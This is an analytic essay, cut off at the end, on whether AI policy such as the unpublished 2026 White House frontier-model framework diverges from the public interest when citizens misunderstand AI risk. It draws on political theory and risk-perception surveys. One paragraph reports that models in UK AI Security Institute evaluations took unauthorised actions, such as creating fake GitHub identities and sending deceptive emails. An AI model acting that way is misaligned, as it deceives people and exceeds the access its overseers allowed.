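# Can AI Policy Diverge from the Public Interest When the Public Does Not Understand AI Risk?

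## The claim and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, agency rules and voluntary agreements through which governments try to limit the harm AI can do while keeping its benefits. Some of it is made with hardly any public involvement. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies met American officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A developer can reportedly hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, but outsiders do not know which models qualify or which "trusted partners" get early access. In September, 28 organisations of the left and the right asked for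 the text in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). By mid-October the White House had still not released it, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

Episodes like this one lie behind a claim about democracy: if citizens cannot form grounded views of AI risk, the rules on that risk may not match what the public wants or what would serve it. A view is grounded when it rests on relevant evidence and would change if the evidence changed. A gap between policy and the public interest is a divergence. (How to define the public interest is itself in dispute, since what people tell pollsters, what they would say after learning more, and what would leave them better off can all differ.)

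The framework is consistent with the worry that AI policy can diverge from the public interest, but does not prove it. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that polls showed the public increasingly in favour of guardrails on AI, and a government check before release is a guardrail. The unpublished text might be quite close to what most Americans would choose. People can be excluded from a decision that still suits them, so it is harder to show that a policy diverges from the public interest than to show that the public had no part in it.

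### What AI risk covers

AI risk is the chance and severity of harm from AI systems. The harms vary enough that a person may understand some well and others hardly at all.

Some harm comes from people who use AI to commit fraud or break into computer systems. Some comes from ordinary use, when a system makes faulty or unfair decisions about individuals. In a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked, President Biden cited discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. AI can also harm society as a whole, through lost jobs or weakened democratic institutions, and this may happen without ill intent or a malfunction. In 2023, 53% of American adults and 64% of British adults expected AI to increase unemployment, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of survey data by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025).

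The last category is loss of human control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them. Mild cases have already occurred. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Models had set up fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Nobody has seen the most extreme outcomes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

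These categories differ in how much a citizen can learn from experience. A fraud victim knows about the missing money. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never find out that a program made the decision. No one has experienced the worst cases of lost control, so a citizen's view of them has to rest on the testimony of specialists, many of whom work for the companies concerned. So "the public does not understand AI risk" could easily be true of one category and false of another.

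### Who makes AI policy

The European Union has passed its AI Act, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership.

Agencies and presidents decide much of the rest. The unpublished framework comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The same agencies also had to design the voluntary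 framework.

American states have also passed AI laws, including New York's and California's on frontier models and Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (June 2026). The federal Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the Colorado law. The case is part of a larger dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law.

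Finally, governments and companies make policy together through voluntary commitments. The Biden administration obtained commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 29 September 2026, six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's official name for AI. The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by a board. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu described it as formalized industry self-regulation.

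The public's formal influence differs in each of these places. Voters can remove legislators. Under a 1946 law, American agencies must publish a proposal and take comments on it before they issue a binding rule. A voluntary agreement requires neither a vote nor a comment period, and much recent federal policy on frontier models has taken that form. This makes it harder to blame the public's absence on ignorance, because even a very well-informed citizen had no formal way to take part in August 2026.

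### Two readings of "without public understanding"

The phrase "policy made without public understanding" can mean either that the public does not understand the risk or that policymakers do not understand the public.

On the first reading, the problem is what citizens know. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which about 73% understood what AI is but people knew less about its specific applications. To judge a risk from AI, people also need some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what might prevent it.

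On the second reading, citizens may know well enough what they want, while officials fail to find out. Aaronson and Moreno studied three consultations, open calls for comments on a proposed policy, and counted 510 responses in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. None of the three governments publicised its call widely, and officials did not appear responsive to the comments they received. The low counts do not settle the matter, because officials can also learn from polls, but polling on AI had gaps too. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI as of April 2025. They suggested that ignoring the public's views may be a strategic error as well as a democratic one, because technologists and policymakers need to understand the people whose lives they will affect.

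The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. The natural remedies are better information and time to think if citizens lack knowledge, and better surveys, wider consultation and some obligation to respond if officials lack knowledge of citizens. Teaching voters about AI would do little good if officials had mistaken a settled public demand for confusion. Each problem can also worsen the other, because officials who assume the public is confused have less reason to consult it, which gives citizens less reason to learn.

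### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many citizens lack grounded perceptions of AI risk.
2. Their opinions then carry little usable information for policymakers, and put little pressure on them.
3. Policymakers act on other inputs, such as advice from companies, specialists and security agencies.
4. Those inputs pull policy away from the public interest.
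5. Informed public input would reduce the gap.

Premise 1 is about the evidence behind people's views, not how worried they should be. Someone terrified of AI because of a film lacks a grounded perception of the risk, and so does someone who feels calm because nothing has gone wrong yet. The public could therefore be too worried or not worried enough, and policy that ignored it could be too lax or too strict.

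Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 without further argument. Some evidence suggests that public opinion on AI is a poor guide for policy. Asked who should regulate AI, respondents to the 21-country survey preferred the companies that develop it, yet only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. An official would struggle to tell from these answers what the public wants done. Dreksler and colleagues add that small changes in terminology can produce very different survey answers. But people who know few facts about AI may still know what they value, such as whether they would accept slower progress in exchange for more safety. People also need much less knowledge to put pressure on officials than to inform them. A voter who could not explain how an AI model works can still oppose a data centre, as a growing share of Americans do.

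Premise 3 looks secure for the framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it. Aaronson and Moreno write that officials generally rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, because the technology changes quickly. It is unclear whether officials do so *because* the public is ill-informed. Officials assessing hacking abilities with classified tests might well consult the same people even if the public were well informed.

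Premise 4 is probably the most contested. Aaronson and Moreno point out that the experts in question often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, in which policy favours the regulated industry's interest over the public's. Still, a person with a stake in a question can be right about it, and specialist advice might serve citizens better than their own first impressions. The framework's critics also disagree about whether it is too weak or too strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation has pushed for more enforceable federal rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that also signed the letter, expects "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.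 Both want the text published, though one of them might approve of its contents.

Premise 5 states the remedy. It could be false even if the first four premises were true, because informed citizens might have no way to make officials listen, or might disagree as much as before.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but fairly plausible premises can combine into a doubtful argument in this way. Doubt about the argument does not make it likely that policy serves the public, since policy can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to what citizens know.

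### Can, does, and because

The argument needs more evidence to support a stronger conclusion. The weakest conclusion is that AI policy *can* diverge from the public interest when the public does not understand AI risk. This requires only that the premises could all be true together, which few people would deny.

A stronger version of the claim is that policy does diverge from the public interest. Testing this requires a standard of the public interest to compare with actual policy. One such standard is expressed preferences, meaning what people say they want now. In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, according to the review by Dreksler and colleagues. Three years later, the federal government responded to a series of safety failures with an accord that relied on companies to police themselves. This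 looks like a divergence, though a weak one, because the poll is old, the accord provides for outside evaluators and mentions possible future laws, and distrust of executives does not imply support for any particular statute. In 2023, most Americans (63%) also believed that government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them effectively.

The strongest version holds that divergence happens *because of* public ignorance. Here a measured gap is not enough. One also has to know what policy would have been if the public had understood the risk. Let *S* be the policy that the public interest calls for, *P* the actual policy and *P′* the policy that the same political system would have produced with an informed public. The part of the gap that ignorance explains is then

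|*P* − *S*| − |*P′* − *S*|.

If strictness is measured from 0 to 10, with *S* at 8 and *P* at 3, the gap is 5 points. If an informed public would have moved policy to 4, ignorance explains one of those points. The other four have some other cause, which could be lobbying money, institutional deadlock, or low salience, meaning that voters give the issue little weight when they judge politicians. If policy would have stayed at 3 even with an informed public, ignorance explains none of the gap, however little people know.

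Nobody can observe *P′* directly. Researchers can brief a random sample of citizens and record how their opinions change, but this mainly helps identify *S*, if *S* means what informed people would want. It doesn't show whether officials would have acted on those opinions. Comparing technologies or countries comes closer to observing *P′* because it involves real policies, but the cases differ in many ways besides public understanding.

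The framework gives a small hint about *P′*. The organisations that asked for its release presumably knew far more about AI risk than the average voter, but they did not get it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), these revealed the framework only "very partly". Knowledge without leverage achieved little here, but this is weak evidence about an informed electorate, because officials would have more reason to fear its votes than a letter. The episode also suggests that policy can cause public ignorance as well as result from it, since citizens can hardly judge how well the government is checking frontier models while it withholds the standards for those checks.

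## What counts as the public interest

Whether the unpublished White House framework diverges from the public interest depends on what the public interest is, and nobody has settled that. A scholar who edited the journal *The Public Interest* for thirty years wrote in *Realizing the public interest* of being less certain how to define the term after reading hundreds of articles. The essay quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who defined the public interest as what people would choose if they "saw clearly, thought rationally, acted disinterestedly and benevolently". A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, for example by being benevolent but badly misinformed.

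When judging AI policy, it helps to distinguish what people want now, what they would want if they were better informed, and what is good for them. On another view, how officials arrived at a policy matters more than its content.

### Preferences and welfare

By the standard of expressed preferences, a policy is in the public interest to the extent that it matches what people say they want now. If the options can be ordered on a line, such as from lax to strict, the usual summary of these preferences is the median, the option with no more than half of people's favourites on either side. If everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, no other option can beat the median in a majority vote.

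The best argument for this standard is that it treats people equally. In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) assumed that a key characteristic of democracy is the government's continuing responsiveness to its citizens' preferences, "considered as political equals". Discounting the views of ill-informed people gives everyone else more say and requires somebody to decide who is ill-informed. Expressed preferences are also the easiest to measure, although question wording affects the answers.

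The strongest objection to the standard is that people can want something because of a factual mistake. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron wants drug B because he wrongly believes it works better than drug A, but B is quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia. A doctor who prescribed B would satisfy Ron's preference and leave him ill. Voters could make the same kind of mistake if they demanded a licensing scheme to stop AI fraud that would barely affect it.

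Harsanyi's solution is to use informed preferences, the preferences a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A. This approach is attractive because outsiders correct only Ron's factual beliefs, while the aim of getting well remains his own. Similarly, a citizen who values job security over faster progress can keep that priority after learning how AI works.

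Some philosophers doubt that this correction makes sense. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers an objection from David Enoch, who compares the procedure to repairing a watch. People repair a watch because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If what is good for people is likewise independent of their desires, then informed desires are only evidence of it. If it is not, there seems to be no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. That seems a good enough reason for policy. A voter who supports a testing law wants the effects she expects it to have, so a law with different effects would not give her what she wants.

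The political objection is harder to answer. If an official claims to know what people *would* want, nothing those people actually say can prove the official wrong.

By the standard of welfare, the best policy is the one under which people's lives go best. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The case for this standard is that policy exists to affect people's lives, including those of people who never notice the effect. Welfare also takes into account how much each person has at stake, whereas a median gives a person who is mildly irritated the same weight as one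 whose career is ruined.

Its weakness is that the theories can disagree about the same policy. Suppose many people are content with an AI companion because they falsely believe that it loves them. A simple hedonist would count their contentment in full. Harsanyi would object that people do not want to live in "a fool's paradise", since they want real love and respect and not just the illusion of them. A regulator would have to choose between these theories before measuring anything, and citizens might reject the choice. Harsanyi avoids some of the difficulty by defining each person's true interests as their informed preferences. Even then, what is best for everyone taken together can differ from what the median informed citizen wants.

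### The procedural view

On the procedural view, a policy serves the public if a fair process produced it, such as one that gave every citizen an equal vote or an equal chance to be heard. The main argument is that people will keep disagreeing about values and welfare. A fair process gives the losers a reason to accept the result, and nobody has to know the right answer beforehand.

But a coin flip is also fair. Most people would object to a government that chose its AI laws by tossing a coin, so they must want more than fairness from the process. One reply is that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. But this reply relies on people's preferences again, and those can rest on mistakes. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that some of democracy's value comes from applying intelligence to political problems.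 He also raises the obvious worry that, if good answers matter, this could justify giving power to a wise elite.

### An invented example

Imagine a country with five citizens, where the strictness of AI policy is scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban). The current policy scores 5. Anna, Ben and Carla want strict rules because they have seen frightening films about AI, but they would be satisfied with 5 if they learned more. Dev and Elif are relaxed about AI because they do not know that a program screens their job applications. If they knew, they would want 7. Dev and Elif each have one and a half times as much at stake as each of the others.

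| Citizen | Wants now | Would want if informed | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carla | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Elif | 4 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Median | 8 | 5 | |

To find the level that is best for welfare, suppose that each citizen would be best off at his or her informed level and loses welfare equal to the stake times the square of the distance from it. At a policy of *x*, the total loss is

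3(*x* − 5)² + 3(*x* − 7)²,

which is smallest when *x* is 6.

The actual policy of 5 is therefore three points too lax by expressed preferences, exactly right by informed preferences and one point too lax by welfare. On the procedural view, whether the policy is in the public interest depends on how it was chosen, for example by a vote of the five citizens or by a private agreement between a minister and an AI company.

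Suppose the government now follows the polls and moves policy from 5 to 8. This closes the gap between policy and the preferences citizens express, but it raises the total welfare loss from 12 to 30. If citizens learned the facts instead, their median expressed preference would fall from 8 to 5, and the gap would close without any change in policy.

The example also shows that the harm from public ignorance can depend on the standard used to define the public interest. If the standard is expressed preferences, a government that does what an ignorant public wants has not diverged from the public interest, and ignorance matters only if it makes citizens easier to ignore. If the standard is informed preferences or welfare, a government can also diverge by doing what the public wants. People who complain that officials neglect public fear of AI and people who complain that officials give in to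 it may be using different standards.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Each gap in the example is measured at a single moment. Political scientists call a match between policy and majority opinion at one moment "congruence". They also study "responsiveness", which is how much policy changes as opinion changes over time or differs from place to place. Policy can have either one without the other.

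*"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) illustrates the difference between the two terms with a minimum wage example. The legal minimum is $11, and citizens want $10 but later change their minds and want $11. If the government does nothing, it is completely unresponsive, yet its policy is now what people want. If it raises the minimum to $12, it matches the $1 change in opinion, but the minimum is still $1 too high. The same could happen with AI. If a government tightened its rules from 3 to 4 on a scale of strictness while public opinion moved from 7 to 8, it would be fully responsive but still four points away from what people wanted.

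Minimum wages in American states come close to a real case. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, estimated the minimum wage that people in each state wanted and compared it with the legal minimum. States where people wanted a higher minimum tended to have one, but in every state the legal minimum was lower than people wanted, by about two dollars on average. The gap was substantially smaller in states with forms of direct democracy.

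More responsive legislators are not always more congruent. Matsusaka tested this with 33 state laws that citizens later challenged in referendums, so legislators and their constituents voted on the same text. Of 4,192 votes by legislators, 66% agreed with the majority in the legislator's district, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Legislators were also responsive, in that each extra percentage point of support in the district was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. But when Matsusaka compared groups of legislators, the more responsive group sometimes agreed with the majority less often. If AI laws tightened as people became more worried, that would therefore be weak evidence that the laws are as strict as people want.

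### Delegates and trustees

A legislator deciding how to vote faces a traditional choice between acting as a delegate, who follows constituents' expressed preferences, and a trustee, who follows his or her own judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate position most strongly with James Madison and the trustee position with Edmund Burke.

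Burke famously made the trustee's case in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, in November 1774, just after they had elected him to Parliament. A colleague had spoken in favour of binding instructions from constituents. Burke answered that a representative should give their wishes great weight, but "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices" his judgment to their opinion. He argued that legislation is a matter of judgment more than of will. Under binding instructions, the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments.

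Uninformed voters make the job harder for both delegates and trustees. On many AI bills, a delegate will have no instructions because most constituents have never heard of the bill. When constituents do have a view, the delegate must follow it even if it rests on a mistake, like a doctor who gives Ron drug B. A trustee can correct the mistake, but only if the trustee knows better than the voters. On AI, a legislator may know little more than voters do, and may have learned much of it from the companies concerned.

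Hanna Pitkin points out in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke's confidence also depended on seeing interests as objective, few in number and largely economic. He thought that an agricultural interest, for example, existed apart from the wishes of any farmer, and that an elite could discover it. AI is hard to fit into this view. A woman might lose her job to one AI system and owe an early cancer diagnosis to another, and it is not obvious where her interest lies.

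Trustees also have to keep their seats. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, he acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues and was probably right. They were so discontented that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, on whom his independence from voters then depended. This is partly why it helps to separate whose judgment a legislator uses from how much the legislator fears losing office. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld makes this distinction in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

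Pitkin thought that each side of the debate was right about part of what representation means. The encyclopedia quotes her view that what a representative does must be in the interest of the people he represents, while "the way he does it must be responsive to the principal's wishes". These wishes need not direct every action, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". On AI policy, this would let a legislator vote against an uninformed majority, but the legislator would then owe constituents an explanation and have reason to reconsider if they still objected after hearing it.

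This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but it works less well the less people know. Pitkin also requires that the people represented do not object to what representatives do in their name. Their silence is not much of an endorsement when they have never heard of a decision or cannot read the text, as with the White House framework.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose that a film about a murderous robot persuades most citizens to demand safety tests for frontier models, and the government requires them. Suppose also that the tests are a good idea and that the same citizens would want them after studying the evidence. The public is right by luck, and the policy matches both its expressed and informed preferences and, if the tests work, promotes welfare too. Under Harsanyi's definitions, the citizens' demand can even be called an informed preference, because it agrees with what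 they would want if they had the relevant information.

So policy can serve the interests of a public without grounded perceptions of AI risk, but nothing ensures that it will keep doing so when the evidence changes. If new evidence showed that the tests were useless, people who had relied on the film would have no reason to change their minds, and policy that kept following their views would begin to diverge from their informed preferences.

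The most attractive version of Estlund's wise elite would be an expert regulator who always does what people would want if they were informed, but never asks them. She would meet the standard of informed preferences perfectly. She might do poorly by expressed preferences, and on the procedural view she would fail however good her decisions were. Many people will feel that something is wrong here, but it is harder to say what, since we are assuming she makes no mistakes.

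The best answer, I think most democrats would say, is that no actual regulator comes with such a guarantee.

Citizens could not tell a perfect regulator from a confident one who was wrong, and could not correct her if she began to make mistakes. Publishing her reasons would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between accountability as punishment for bad conduct and accountability as explaining what one has done and why. A regulator who never consulted anyone could still be accountable in the second sense, and outsiders could then check her facts, though they would find it much harder to check her claims about what people would want.

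### Estimating informed preferences

Nobody can check such claims directly, because informed preferences are what people would want in a situation they are not in. Harsanyi calls them "theoretical constructs" and accepts that, unlike actual preferences, they are not directly observable. Sobel had earlier gone further in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), arguing that defining a person's well-being as what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable.

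Policy can rely on opinion that is better informed, even if not fully informed. Researchers can estimate statistically how opinion would differ if people knew more, or brief a random sample and have its members discuss the issue, as deliberative polls do. Referendums are another approximation, since, as Matsusaka notes, if a campaign changes people's minds, the result reflects their preferences after hearing its arguments. But each method gives people only some facts, from some sources, and different facts might have led them to a different answer. A well-funded campaign can also mislead voters.

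Also, some of the relevant information about AI does not exist yet. No one can tell citizens whether future systems will escape human control. Harsanyi suggests handling uncertainty about the future by listing the likely scenarios and giving them reasonable probabilities, using the best information available. But experts who disagree about those probabilities could brief the same citizens and leave them with different preferences. If one reasonable briefing led the median citizen to want a strictness of 5 and another led to 7, a policy of 5 would match informed preferences under the first briefing and miss them by two points under the second. The estimate of informed preferences should therefore be a range, and only a policy well outside that range would clearly diverge from them.

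## What people understand about AI risk

The argument's first premise is that many citizens lack grounded perceptions of AI risk. A grounded perception must respond to evidence, and the person who holds it must know the main kinds of harm and roughly how likely and severe each one is. This doesn't require technical expertise. Most drivers know that drunk driving is dangerous without knowing what alcohol does to the brain. They learned it from people they had good reason to believe, and citizens could learn about AI risk in the same way.

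No survey described below tests all of this. Researchers have mostly asked citizens and experts to rate the same risks and compared their answers. This is a fair test of citizens' understanding only if both groups mean the same thing by "risk", and older research on other hazards suggests that they do not.

### Dread and the unknown

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of "psychometric" research, which uses rating scales to measure how people see hazards. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how well scientists understand it. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding characteristics whose ratings rise and fall together, they found that two factors accounted for much of the pattern.

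Hazards score high on the "dread" factor when they seem uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears the harm. They score high on the "unknown" factor when they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Lay people's judgments of overall risk depended mainly on dread, while experts' judgments followed expected annual deaths much more closely.

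The two groups therefore ranked hazards differently. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first out of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

A gap between lay people's and experts' risk rankings is not enough to show that either group is mistaken. When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers somewhat resembled the technical estimates, but they did not judge risk by deaths alone. For example, a hazard that kills 100 people every year and one with a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once both kill 100 people a year on average. Someone who understands this can still reasonably fear the second more, because a disaster on that scale could destroy a whole town. Lay people do also make factual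 mistakes, such as when a vivid news story makes a rare accident seem common.

Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both factors. A biased hiring program is hard to observe but probably inspires less dread. If Slovic's results carry over to AI, even well-informed citizens might worry more about loss of control than its number of victims so far would suggest.

### Experts and the public on AI

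*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is an early comparison of expert and public views of AI risk. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and 396 registered American voters. Each person rated 18 risks, from loss of privacy to human extinction, on how likely they were in the next decade or two and how great their impact would be.

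Voters rated AI risks higher than experts did for both likelihood and impact, and the gap was larger for impact. They were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists building AI weapons. Yet both groups thought that existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones but would have a greater impact. This suggests that voters could distinguish likelihood from impact.

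The expert half of the comparison is weak. The team emailed 8,000 researchers, but only about 1.5% finished the survey, and researchers who were especially worried or relaxed may have been more willing to answer.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied Slovic's approach to a wider range of outcomes. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They then asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, to each rate 15 of the statements, chosen at random. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated personal risk at 35 on average, and the experts rated it at 19. For benefit, the averages were −5 for the public and 15 for the experts.

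Although their average ratings differed, the two groups agreed a good deal about which outcomes were likelier and which were better. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between their ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value, meaning how positive or negative the outcome would be if it happened. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together.

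| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −48 / −44 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
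| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −78 / −40 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |

Experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that divides society or knows everything about a person. The expert averages come from about 25 people per statement, so small differences mean little, but the results don't fit a simple division between calm experts and a frightened public.

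Experts and the public both thought that AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they gave the risk nearly the same rating. But experts were neutral about this overall, while the public was clearly against it. One likely reason is that experts felt safer. They rated the risk that AI would threaten their own professional future at −13, compared with the public's 15. Teaching citizens more about AI would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the two groups have different things at stake.

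Experts and the public also weighed risks and benefits differently, and no fact about AI determines which weighting is right. When Brauner and colleagues used people's risk and benefit ratings to predict their overall view of AI, benefit counted about three times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public.

Members of the public rated the destruction of humanity about as bad as personal loneliness, at −43 and −44. Hardly anyone can really believe this, so the public's apparent difficulty in judging severity probably reflects the survey more than what participants think. The typical participant finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgments. Careless answers would also pull every average towards zero, which may partly explain why the public's ratings varied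 less from statement to statement than the experts' did.

### When the experts disagree

It is hard to test whether the public understands AI risk, mainly because AI experts disagree widely about the gravest risks. A "grounded" view therefore cannot be defined as one that agrees with the experts.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, also mentions critics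 who thought such claims sounded more like religion than research. People who dismiss the risk and people who are very worried about it can both find specialists who agree with them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "indeterminate" whether experts are too complacent or voters too alarmed. Experts may have reasons to play down risks they could be creating, while voters may react to emotive subjects such as terrorism. Expertise in building AI is also of limited help in predicting how it will affect society. According to research that Brauner and colleagues cite, experts' forecasts tend to be only slightly more accurate than lay people's. In their own study, the public rated it much more likely than experts did (44 against 19) that AI would independently write scientific articles within ten years, and the public now looks closer to the truth.

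For a disputed risk, a fairer test of understanding seems to be whether people know that specialists disagree, roughly how far apart they are, and what evidence would support each side. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone, or that it never could, fails this test. Someone who puts the chance at 1% or 20% might pass, depending on their reasons. None of these surveys collected reasons, so they cannot show how many citizens have a grounded view of the risk of losing control of AI.

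Some other harms are much less disputed. Chatbots invent facts, and criminals use AI to deceive people. Researchers can reasonably check whether citizens know about these harms.

### What people notice and miss

Most people in the 21-country survey understood what AI is. But Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which only a minority of Americans could reliably identify AI in everyday situations.

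*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) tested awareness more directly, by asking people what could go wrong. In August 2025, 960 Americans each read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many based on real incidents. In one, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Half of the scenario versions ended before anything went wrong, and participants had to imagine a failure themselves. The other half described the failure (in this case, Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts), and participants judged how likely it was.

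People who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers. About 27% of the responses mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned otherwise poor output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' improper collection or use of data, although both are common in publicly reported incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that people tend to notice the failures they experience directly. For example, a user can see a chatbot's factual error but not where the company got its training data.

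The method may have exaggerated part of this gap, because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people will imagine themselves deliberately causing harm. The sample was also unusual, since 93% already used generative AI. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. Less experienced people might notice fewer bad answers but more of some other problems. The few non-users in the sample raised improper use of data more often than users did, and one described generative AI as built on "the theft of intellectual properties".

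Participants' answers also depended heavily on the question. When asked in general terms about AI's impact, 43% gave only positive comments, and the others mostly mentioned social or environmental harms such as job losses. When given a concrete scenario, participants thought of many more dangers, including physical injury, financial loss and legal trouble. They thought most of these were likely in real life, whereas participants in an earlier study of chatbot risks, which did not use scenarios, judged most risks unlikely. People may therefore know about risks that they don't think of when a poll simply asks what worries them about AI, and such a poll could underestimate what they know.

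On this evidence, the public is least likely to understand harms that users don't see, such as improper data collection or a biased screening program, and most likely to understand the everyday unreliability of chatbots, which many users have discovered for themselves.

### Five headlines

A grounded view also has to respond to evidence. The best experiments on how opinions about AI risk change come from a dispute over whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Some critics say it does, which would mean that the most prominent warnings leave the public with a worse understanding of the risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version of this argument, in which such talk creates hype and investment that distract from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that the arrival of ChatGPT brought in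 the investment, which then raised concern about existential risk.

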